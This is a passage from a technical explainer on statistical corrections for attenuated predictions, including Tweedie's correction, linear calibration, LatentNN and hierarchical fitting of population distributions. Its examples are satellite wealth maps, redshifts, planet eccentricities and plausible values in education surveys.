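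Let p be the density of outcomes, meaning how common each value is. The slope of log p at y is the proportional rate at which cases become more common as y increases. It is positive below a peak in the density and negative above it. A formula from the 1950s named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie gives the average prediction among cases with outcome y:

average of g = y + σ² × (slope of log p at y).

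Above the peak the slope is negative and the average prediction is too low, which is attenuation.

To reverse it, a user would need the slope of log p for the outcomes, which nobody has observed in the new population. But because Y is g plus independent noise, that slope equals the average, over cases with outcome y, of the same slope for the density of predictions. Call this density q. Substituting and rearranging gives

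y = average of [g − σ² × (slope of log q at g)].

The quantity in brackets is the corrected prediction. To compute it, the user needs only the predictions, which are enough to estimate q, and a value for σ² from the team that made the map. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ² is 100. Where predictions become 2 per cent rarer with each extra point of wealth, the correction adds 2 points.

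The exam example confirms the minus sign. The predictions X/2 have mean 0 and variance 0.5, and so do the errors. For a normal density with that mean and variance, the slope of log q at g is −2g, so the corrected prediction is g − 0.5 × (−2g) = 2g, which is X. Linear calibration gives the same result. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud show that the two corrections have the same form whenever the predictions are normally distributed.

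With a plus sign, the same calculation would turn every prediction into 0. The formula ordinarily has a plus sign because it is used to reduce the noise in a measurement by moving the measurement toward more common values. The study's appendix also describes a variant for predictions that equal kY plus independent noise, which uses a plus sign and then divides by k. According to the appendix, this variant gives debiased estimates. In the exam example, though, it turns X/2 into X/4, and dividing by 0.5 then gives X/2 again, so the attenuation doesn't change. With k set to 1, the result would be X/4, which makes the attenuation worse. The study's experiments use the minus sign.

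The two corrections give different results when the predictions have more than one peak. If most villages have predictions near 20 and most city neighbourhoods near 60, linear calibration with k = 0.79 widens the gap between the two centres from 40 to about 51 points. Tweedie's correction spreads out the predictions around each centre but barely moves the centres themselves, if few predictions lie in between. When the images show clearly which places are urban, the gap of 40 may well have been right, and Tweedie's correction largely keeps it.

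This protection is only partial. In the example where the model knows each student's school, the two groups of predictions overlap a good deal. Tweedie's correction would give a gap of about 1.8, compared with almost 2 from linear calibration and a true gap of 1.2. Like linear calibration, the correction is unbiased for a comparison only if the prediction is unrelated to the group among cases with the same true outcome.

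### How the corrections performed

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud first ran a simulation in which they knew the true treatment effects. They generated outcomes that depended on a treatment and a background variable, converted each outcome into 100 numbers using a neural network with random weights, and trained a second network to recover the outcome from those numbers. The second network's R² was about 0.5. They repeated this for 51 treatment effects between −2 and 2 and regressed the estimated effects on the true ones.

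| Method | Average absolute error | Slope of estimated on true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Tweedie's correction | 0.04 | 0.995 |
| Linear calibration | 0.05 | 1.008 |
| PPI with 10 per cent of cases labelled | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Modified loss | 0.37 | 0.641 |
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.535 |

The uncorrected slope is close to R², as theory predicts. Both rescaling methods and PPI remove the attenuation, but PPI's estimates are noisier because they rely on a small labelled sample. The modified loss removes less than a quarter of the attenuation here, although it worked well on the survey data.

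However, the simulation favours the rescaling methods. Its 100 numbers depend on the treatment only through the outcome, so the condition on e holds by construction. The condition may not hold for real satellite images.

The first comparison on the survey data used average wealth in local regions, roughly the size of municipalities. The uncorrected slope was 0.83. Tweedie's correction raised it to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. For regions with at least 100 clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99.

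They then looked at aid projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For each funder and sector, such as health or transport, they compared the average wealth of villages surveyed three to eight years after a project in the same region with that of villages elsewhere. They made each comparison once with surveyed wealth and again with predicted wealth.

| Method | Slope of predicted on surveyed differences | Average absolute error (points) |
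|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| PPI with 10 per cent of cases labelled | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Linear calibration | 1.22 | about 3.0 |

Linear calibration made the estimates four times worse than no correction. According to the paper's discussion, both corrections bring these estimates into line with the survey data, but the figures in its appendix show this only for Tweedie's. A small calibration sample doesn't explain the result, because the slope was 1.22 or 1.23 with 50, 500 or 5,000 calibration cases. The slope was this high because the predictions had already captured 96 per cent of these differences, and 0.96/0.79 is 1.22.

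So the same map has a slope of 0.79 for single villages, 0.83 for regions and 0.96 for the aid comparisons. This is probably because images distinguish rich regions from poor ones much better than they distinguish neighbouring villages. Similarly, a model that uses the school as a feature gets the school averages right but still shrinks differences within schools. A k measured on villages is then too small for comparisons between large areas.

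This also weakens the paper's advice to regress held-out predictions on outcomes, correct the predictions if the slope is clearly below 1, and use linear calibration if the relation looks straight. Here, that procedure would lead a user to the method that quadrupled the error. A better check is to find comparisons in the held-out data that resemble the planned one, such as gaps between regions, and see how well the predictions reproduce them.

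Tweedie's correction did well on the aid data partly because of how the team set σ. They recommend estimating it from errors on the training data, although the derivation concerns errors on new cases, because the correction based on held-out errors overshot more the longer the network trained. Overfitting makes the training errors smaller, which makes the correction smaller too. The team chose this method by looking at results on a task where the outcomes were known. A smaller correction would also explain why the regional slope reached only 0.90, since small regions are more attenuated than the groups in the aid comparisons and need a larger correction.

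The gain was modest, at 0.12 points on a 100-point scale, and some comparisons got worse. In the survey, villages near Chinese education projects were 13.02 points richer than others. The gap was 13.01 points in the raw predictions and 13.36 after the correction. When the team weighted the villages by country, survey year and whether they were urban, the correction lowered the total error only in comparisons with more than 200 villages near projects. The correction helped more when the training data were of poor quality. After the team randomly shuffled 30 per cent of the training and calibration labels, the average error was 3.91 points without the correction and 1.32 with it.

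PPI became more accurate than Tweedie's correction once enough labels from the new population were available. More labels keep reducing PPI's error, but if σ is wrong or a condition fails, Tweedie's correction has a bias that more data can't remove.

It is also unclear how far the aid test's results apply to real treatment effects. The 20-point difference between places with and without Chinese transport projects is surely due mostly to where the projects were placed. The test shows that the map reproduces large differences between regions. A randomised programme that makes some villages slightly richer than their neighbours is a harder case, because the relevant slope may be 0.79 or lower. If people spend a programme's cash on things satellites cannot see, the predictions may not change at all.

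### Outcome-calibrated regression

A researcher who fits the model can also build the correction into the fitting. Lee and Chen's *outcome-calibrated regression* minimises squared error, as least squares does, but only among formulas whose predictions have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 when regressed on the training outcomes.

Lee and Chen suggest applying the method to *ageing clocks*, among other uses. These clocks estimate a person's age from biological measurements so that researchers can study who seems older than their years. Attenuation distorts this comparison. If the average age is 50 and k is 0.7, the typical 80-year-old gets a prediction of 71 and the typical 20-year-old gets 29, so old people seem to age slowly and young people fast. Lee and Chen tested the method only on simulated data.

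For a linear model with an intercept, the method amounts to linear calibration. Fixing the slope at 1 fixes the covariance between predictions and outcomes. Minimising squared error then means making the variance of the predictions as small as possible, which the least-squares formula does when its coefficients are divided by R². The loss of accuracy is therefore the same as that calculated for calibrated marks. In the simulations where the features explained five sixths of the variance, the mean squared error rose from about 0.24 to 0.29. Where they explained a third, it rose from about 1 to 3, whereas predicting the average for everyone would have given 1.5.

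The method uses the R² from the training sample, which is too high when there are many features. With 50 features, 100 cases and a true R² of 0.5, the training R² is typically about 0.75. The method divides by 0.75 when it should divide by 0.5, so the slope on new cases is about 0.67 instead of 1. Linear calibration avoids this by measuring k on held-out cases.

Lee and Chen also estimated the slope of the outcome on another variable, W. The true slope was 0.5. Slopes from ordinary predictions averaged between 0.002 and 0.013, and their 95 per cent intervals never contained the true value. Slopes from outcome-calibrated predictions averaged 0.26 to 0.66, and their intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. But the estimates from single datasets had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.3, so any one of them was too imprecise to be of much use.

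The features in this simulation appear to have had no relation to the outcome. Unrelated features still produce a training R² of about the number of features divided by the number of cases, which is 0.01 for two features and 200 cases. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.01 gives 0.005, the average slope that Lee and Chen report for that setting, and the same calculation matches their results for the other settings. The correction then divides a chance pattern by 0.01 and cannot supply information that the features lack. The only sign of this problem is a wide interval. The method is useful when the features explain most of the outcome, the cases far outnumber the features, and W is unrelated to the remaining error.

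### LatentNN

When attenuation comes from noise in the features, another option is to estimate the noise-free features. Ting's LatentNN does this for neural networks. It extends *Deming regression*, which fits a straight line when both variables contain measurement error.

Each training case gets an extra unknown for every feature, its latent value, which starts at the observed value. Training then adjusts the network and the latent values together to minimise

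sum of (y − network's output at the latent value)²/σ_y² + sum of (observed feature − latent value)²/σ_x²,

where σ_y and σ_x are the standard deviations of the errors in the outcome and the feature. The first sum moves latent values to where the network fits the outcomes, and the second keeps them near the measurements.

For a straight line through the origin, y = βx, the best latent value is a weighted average of the measured x and y/β, the x implied by the outcome. If β is 2 and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. A case with a measured x of 3 and an outcome of 2 then gets a latent value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The outcome gets more weight because an error of 1 in y shifts the implied x by only 0.5.

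Ting tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 training cases. The slopes below come from regressing predictions on true outcomes when the noise is as large as the true spread of the features, which is a severe test.

| Features | Ordinary network | LatentNN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| 3, all responding to the same quantity | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With 10 or 30 such features, LatentNN reached about 0.9 at this noise level and about 1 once the spread was at least twice the noise. Three features are harder than one because there are more latent values to estimate, and harder than ten because there are too few features to constrain one another's estimates.

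The results were similar for simulated stellar spectra, from which the network predicted a star's metallicity, its content of elements heavier than helium. With 10 or 30 points of the spectrum, LatentNN kept the slope at about 0.95 or above even when the noise was 10 per cent of the star's light. With three points at that noise level, the slope was only 0.5, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary network. Astronomers care about such cases because some elements leave only two or three usable lines in a spectrum, and because attenuation makes the rare metal-poor stars look ordinary.

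Ting recommends the method when the true spread is between about 2 and 10 times the noise, with 1,000 to 100,000 training cases and 10 to 100 informative features. Above that range there is little attenuation to correct, and below it the results vary more between training runs. The user must also know the size of the errors, σ_x, because setting it too low leaves some attenuation and setting it too high can overcorrect.

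LatentNN estimates the relationship between the true quantities, but the measurement for a new case is still noisy. If the network has learned that ability equals the noise-free mark, it predicts X for a new student with mark X, as linear calibration does, and its risk is 1 instead of 0.5. Ting therefore tunes the network by how close the slope comes to 1 rather than by its error on individual cases.

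The method also removes only the attenuation that noisy features cause. In Ting's tests, the true features determine the outcome completely. If true ability explained only half of the variation in salaries, a network that had learned exactly how salary depends on ability would still make predictions that have a slope of 0.5 when regressed on real salaries, because the other half depends on things that no exam measures.

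## Recovering a population's distribution from uncertain individual estimates

Linear calibration and Tweedie's correction start from one number per case. Some models instead return, for each galaxy, planet or pupil, a probability for every possible true value. This distribution is called a *posterior*, and it shows whether a galaxy's distance, for example, is almost certain or little more than a guess. Astronomers have often described a population by averaging its members' posteriors, a method they call stacking. The average is usually wrong because each posterior combines evidence about the case with an assumption about the population.

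### Posteriors and likelihoods

Bayes's rule makes the posterior proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood. The *prior* is the distribution the analyst assumes for the true value before seeing the case's data. The *likelihood* gives the probability of those data for each possible true value.

In the exam example, the prior is a normal distribution of ability with mean 0 and variance 1. For a student with a mark of 3, the likelihood is a bell curve centred on 3 with variance 1. Multiplying the two gives a posterior with variance 0.5 and mean 1.5, which is the halved mark. A penalty acts as a prior in the same way, and so does a training sample, as Hogg and Villar point out.

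Suppose the ministry applies the same prior in a region with stronger students, whose abilities have mean 1 and variance 1. Their marks average 1, so their posteriors average 0.5. Increasing the number of students from 10,000 to a million reduces the standard error of this average from 0.007 to 0.0007, but the average stays at 0.5 because the same prior is applied to every student. About 16 per cent of these students have an ability above 2, compared with 7 per cent in the averaged posteriors.

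To avoid this, the ministry can fit a population distribution to the likelihoods. If abilities have mean m and variance s², marks have mean m and variance s² + 1. The observed marks are therefore most probable when m is the average mark, which is 1, and s² is the variance of the marks minus 1, which is 2 − 1 = 1. With 10,000 students, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.014, twice that of the averaged posteriors, but the estimate is centred on the true mean.

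Averaging the likelihoods would not work either. The raw marks have a variance of 2, with 1 from ability and 1 from luck. Replacing each mark with a bell curve of variance 1 and averaging the curves raises the variance to 3. Hogg, Myers and Bovy (2010), in *Inferring the eccentricity distribution*, describe this as a tempting mistake that adds the measurement noise a second time. An analyst who averages posteriors under a flat prior, believing that the prior assumes nothing, makes the same mistake.

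### When averaging posteriors works

If the ministry's prior for the stronger region had mean 1 and variance 1, a student with mark X would get a posterior centred on (X + 1)/2. The averaged posteriors would then have mean 1 and variance 1, as they should. In general, averaging posteriors over many cases recovers the prior when the cases come from that prior. This is why the ministry got exactly 5 per cent when it added up the students' probabilities of being below the threshold.

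According to Malz (2021), *How not to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates*, stacking recovers the true distribution if either the data determine each case's value almost exactly or the prior already equals the true distribution. Malz proves the second condition is sufficient when the data carry no information, but the exam example shows that it is also sufficient when they are partly informative. An analyst who knew that the prior was right would have little reason to estimate the population's distribution. Malz thinks stacking remained in use in astronomy because earlier surveys came close to meeting these conditions, and expects surveys of fainter, more distant galaxies to violate them badly.

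A training sample drawn at random from the population gives the right prior for the whole population but not for groups within it. Reporting a full distribution for each student therefore does not correct the estimated gap between the two schools.

Comparing the prior with the averaged posteriors can reveal that the prior is wrong, as it does in the stronger region, where the prior has mean 0 but the posteriors average 0.5. The ministry can then use the averaged posteriors as a new prior, recompute every posterior and average again. Repeating this raises the mean to 0.75, then 0.875, and eventually 1. This procedure, called the EM algorithm, gives the same answer as fitting the population's distribution to the likelihoods.

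### Many posteriors for one value

When all the cases share a single true value, there is no spread to estimate, and the analyst should multiply the likelihoods from the individual cases. Multiplying the posteriors would again count the prior once per case instead of once overall.

The laboratory's 100 measurements of a true value of 1 each have variance 1. With the same prior as for the exam, each posterior has a precision of 2. Multiplying normal curves adds their precisions, so the product of the 100 posteriors has a precision of 200 and a standard deviation of 0.07. It is centred near 0.5, seven standard deviations from the truth, because half of its precision comes from 100 copies of the prior. With more measurements, its centre converges on half the true value.

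*Divide-and-Conquer* (2026) runs into this problem when it fits a psychological model of quick decisions to data split into Q parts. It multiplies the Q posteriors, takes random draws from the product, and weights each draw by 1/(prior density)^(Q − 1) to restore a single prior. This can work well when Q is small, but in the laboratory example the draws cluster around 0.5 and almost never land near 1, so no weighting could recover the right answer. The laboratory would instead have to remove the 99 extra priors by formula or go back to the measurements.

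### Fitting the population of planets and galaxies

Hogg, Myers and Bovy wanted to infer the distribution of *eccentricity* among planets and double stars. Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1. Because it cannot be negative, noise tends to make circular orbits look elongated, so the best-fitting values are too high on average. Including more planets in a histogram of these values does not correct its mean.

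Their method is *hierarchical*, meaning that it models the population and its members together. It needs only random draws from each planet's posterior and the prior behind them. To score a candidate population, the analyst divides the density the candidate gives each draw by the density the prior gave it. Dividing by the prior's density removes the prior from the posterior, leaving the likelihood. The analyst then averages the ratios over each planet's draws and multiplies the averages across planets.

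For example, suppose the prior is flat, with density 1 everywhere. One planet has eccentricity draws of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and another has draws of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. One candidate population has density 2 below 0.5 and none above. It scores (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33 on the first planet and 0.67 on the second, for a product of 0.89. A candidate that spreads eccentricities evenly scores 1 on both, so it fits these two planets slightly better.

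Hogg and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with 30 velocity measurements each, using samples of 300 and of 30 systems and two different true distributions. In all four tests, the fitted distribution was far closer to the true one than the histogram of best fits was. Keeping 50 draws per planet instead of 100,000 made the results only slightly worse.

They also kept systems whose signals were lost in noise. The posterior for such a system is nearly the same as the prior, so its average ratio is close to 1 for every candidate and it hardly affects the fit. They then used the fitted population as the prior for each planet, which improved the individual estimates and moved those for the noisiest systems close to the population mean. Shrinkage is still right for the individual planets, but the analyst applies it after estimating the population. According to *No strong associations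 between eccentricity and orbital architecture in Kepler compact multis* (2026), the method is fast becoming standard for the eccentricities of planets around other stars.

Cosmologists have a similar problem with *redshift*, the stretching of a galaxy's light as the universe expands, which indicates the galaxy's distance. Measuring redshift precisely requires a detailed spectrum, but for faint galaxies, surveys estimate it from brightness in a few colour filters. *How to obtain the redshift distribution from probabilistic redshift estimates* (Malz and Hogg, 2020) divides the prior out of each galaxy's posterior, fits a population distribution, and compares the result with two common shortcuts: stacking and a histogram of each galaxy's most probable redshift.

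Each test used 10,000 simulated galaxies, with errors modelled on the requirements for LSST, the Rubin Observatory's sky survey. The table shows how much information about the true distribution each shortcut lost, as a multiple of the information the hierarchical fit lost.

| Problem in the individual estimates | Stacking | Most probable values |
|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| About 10% of galaxies with random estimates | 10 | less than 10 |
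| 10% of galaxies all given the same wrong redshift | 10 | 20 |
| Random estimates for some galaxies at one true redshift | 5 | 20 |
| Constant bias, ten times the permitted level | 4 | 2 |
| Uneven prior, as from matching galaxies to template spectra | 5–20 | 5–20 |
| Prior that favours low redshifts, as from a typical training set | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |

Ratios can be large because the hierarchical fit's loss is very small, so a ratio of 1,000 doesn't mean that the shortcut is wrong by a factor of 1,000. But the last row describes a common situation, because training sets contain only galaxies bright enough for a spectrum, and most of those are nearby.

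The simulations give the hierarchical fit an advantage, because Malz and Hogg generated the posteriors from the same model that the fit assumes and supplied the correct prior. When they wrongly assumed a flat prior, the fitted distribution was strongly biased too.

For a population, the analyst first averages over each galaxy's possible redshifts and then multiplies the results across galaxies. Multiplying first would be correct only if all the galaxies shared one redshift, as the laboratory's measurements share one true value. Malz and Hogg begin their derivation with the right order, but their final formula reverses it. Their fits recovered the true distribution, so their code presumably uses the right order.

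### Plausible values

Education researchers solved much the same problem in the 1980s. National surveys cover a wide syllabus, but each pupil has time for only a fraction of the questions. *What are plausible values and why are they useful?* (von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy) gives the example of a mathematics assessment with 270 minutes of questions, of which each pupil answers 90 minutes' worth. The survey therefore measures individuals poorly, and the errors do not cancel in group results. The best estimate of each pupil's score is shrunk toward an average, so the estimates together have too little spread.

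The solution is to draw several random values, called *plausible values*, from each pupil's posterior distribution. *Inferences About Latent Populations From Complex Samples* (1985) proposed the underlying idea of representing each unseen ability by a distribution that depends on the observed answers. *Randomization-Based Inference about Latent Variables from Complex Samples* (Mislevy, 1991) developed this idea using multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin had devised for missing survey data.

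In the exam example, a plausible value is half the mark plus random noise of variance 0.5. The halved marks also have variance 0.5, so plausible values have the correct variance of 1, and 5 per cent of them fall below −1.645. For a single student, a plausible value is a worse estimate than the halved mark, with a risk of 1 rather than 0.5.

Von Davier and colleagues simulated 4,000 pupils, half of high and half of low socioeconomic status, who each answered 8 questions from a pool of 56. The table compares the true abilities with three sets of estimates.

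| | True ability | Best score, answers only | Best score, answers and status | Plausible values, answers and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, all pupils | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation, high-status pupils | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Gap between status groups | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 10th percentile, all pupils | −1.30 | −1.15 | −1.16 | −1.28 |

Adding status to the model nearly restored the gap between the groups, but it made the best estimates of individual scores even less spread out within each group. Only plausible values came close to both the true gap and the true spread within groups.

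Analysts can undo the benefit by averaging each pupil's plausible values before doing anything else. This cancels the random part and brings back the shrunken scores, and in the simulation the overall standard deviation fell to 0.88. The analyst should calculate the result separately for each set of draws, usually five, and average the five results. The variance of that average is

average sampling variance + (1 + 1/K) × variance of the K results,

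where K is the number of sets. The second term accounts for not knowing the abilities. If the sampling variance averages 0.0004 and the five results have a variance of 0.0001, the total is 0.00052, which is 30 per cent more than an analyst would report after treating one set as real scores.

### Why the background variables must be in the model

Plausible values have the right overall spread even when their relation to other variables is wrong. If the ministry draws them from marks alone, the estimated gap between the two schools and the estimated effect of tutoring are both half their true size, just as they are with halved marks. The random noise is unrelated to school or tutoring, so it widens the distribution without restoring either difference.

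The draws are as attenuated as the halved marks. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) reports how large this effect can be in simulations with 1,000 people. For true values between 1.5 and 2, plausible values averaged 0.09 too low when the reliability of the measurements was 0.94, and 0.40 too low when it was 0.80. (Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences.)

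Among von Davier and colleagues' pupils who answered four of the eight questions correctly, those of high status had an average true ability of 0.21 and those of low status −0.30. A model that uses only the answers gives both groups the same posterior. Including status lets the model estimate from all the pupils how the groups differ and centre each posterior accordingly.

Survey organisations therefore need to include every variable that anyone might analyse in the model before making the draws. A researcher who later links the pupils to new data, such as air pollution near their homes, will find a relation with ability that is weaker than the true one, except to the extent that variables already in the model account for that relation.

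Leaving a variable out of the model that produces the plausible values can also be worse than using the best score. Regressing salary on halved marks gives the correct slope of €4,000 per unit of ability, but regressing it on plausible values drawn from marks alone gives €2,000, because the added noise flattens the slope. The model that produces the draws has to include salary.

### Constrained estimates

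A school inspectorate may want to publish one figure per school, without random draws, and have the figures vary as much as the schools truly do. In 1984 the statistician Thomas Louis proposed estimates for this purpose that minimise squared error, subject to the constraint that their mean and variance match those the analyst expects for the true values.

The expected variance of the true values has two parts, the variance of the posterior means and the average posterior variance. To match it, the analyst multiplies each posterior mean's distance from the overall mean by

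√(1 + average posterior variance / variance of the posterior means).

In the exam example both variances are 0.5, so the factor is √2 and the halved marks become 0.707X. This is the middle one of the three scalings compared earlier, and its risk for one student is well below that of a plausible value.

The constraint fixes the mean and variance but not the shape of the distribution. It also does not correct gaps between groups that the model leaves out. The two schools' constrained estimates would differ by 0.85, still well below the true difference of 1.2.

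### Missing likelihoods and wrong population models

A hierarchical fit needs each individual's likelihood, or a posterior with a known prior, and most prediction models cannot supply either. A neural network trained on squared error returns a single number close to the posterior mean. Even when a model returns a full posterior, its prior may be unknown. Malz and Hogg warn that the prior isn't necessarily the histogram of the training redshifts, because some training galaxies can influence the model more than others, and their influence may depend on the random numbers used to initialize training. They ask developers to publish likelihoods, or posteriors with a known prior.

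Hogg and Villar see promise in models that predict the features from the outcome. In the exam example, such a model would learn the likelihood, in which marks equal ability plus noise of variance 1. Having too many strong students in the training sample would change the best prediction of ability from marks, but not this likelihood.

An analyst who has only predictions can treat each one as a measurement. Held-out cases show how predictions are distributed at each true value. For the rule X/2, this distribution is normal with mean Y/2 and variance 0.25. In the stronger region, the predictions have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Dividing the mean by 0.5 recovers the true mean of 1, and subtracting 0.25 from the variance and then dividing by 0.5² recovers the true variance, also 1. This method extends linear calibration to the whole distribution and fails under the same conditions.

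Another option is to train on simulated cases, so that the analyst chooses the prior. *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* (2024) does this for galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. It fits a population distribution to the galaxies' posteriors, then revises each posterior by replacing the training prior with that distribution. But any bias in the original posteriors carries over into the population model and then into the revised individual estimates, where it may be larger than before.

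Reusing draws from old posteriors also works only in regions that contain draws. For this reason, *Constraints on the population level distribution of nearby Dark Matter halo shapes* (2026) keeps every candidate population within the range of the original prior. *Population-informed priors in gravitational-wave astronomy* (2021) reports a failed attempt to reweight whole combinations, each made of one draw per event and one draw of the population, because the 1,000 to 10,000 public draws per event were too few. Hogg and colleagues could use only 50 draws per planet because they averaged over each planet's draws separately, so no single combination had to suit all the planets at once.

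The estimate also depends on which population distributions the analyst allows. Suppose 90 per cent of cases have a true value of 0 and 10 per cent have a true value of 4, and the analyst fits a normal distribution to measurements with variance 1. The fit gets the mean of 0.4 and the variance of 1.44 right, but it puts only 1.5 per cent of cases above 3 instead of 10 per cent, and more cases would not correct this. A flexible population model avoids this error but can fit chance features of the data, so Hogg and colleagues used a histogram of 20 steps with a prior that favours small differences between neighbouring steps. When there are few cases, the prior can affect the result. *The Impact of Bayesian Hyperpriors on the Population-Level Eccentricity Distribution* (2022) examines this effect for directly imaged planets.

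Errors in the likelihood carry over to the fitted population. If the exam's noise variance is really 1.5 and the ministry assumes 1, the fitted variance of ability is 1.5 instead of 1. The fit also assumes that errors are independent across cases, although telescopes and exam papers affect many cases in the same way. If one easy question raised every mark by 0.1, the fitted mean for 10,000 students in the stronger region would be 1.1 instead of 1, with a reported standard error of only 0.014.
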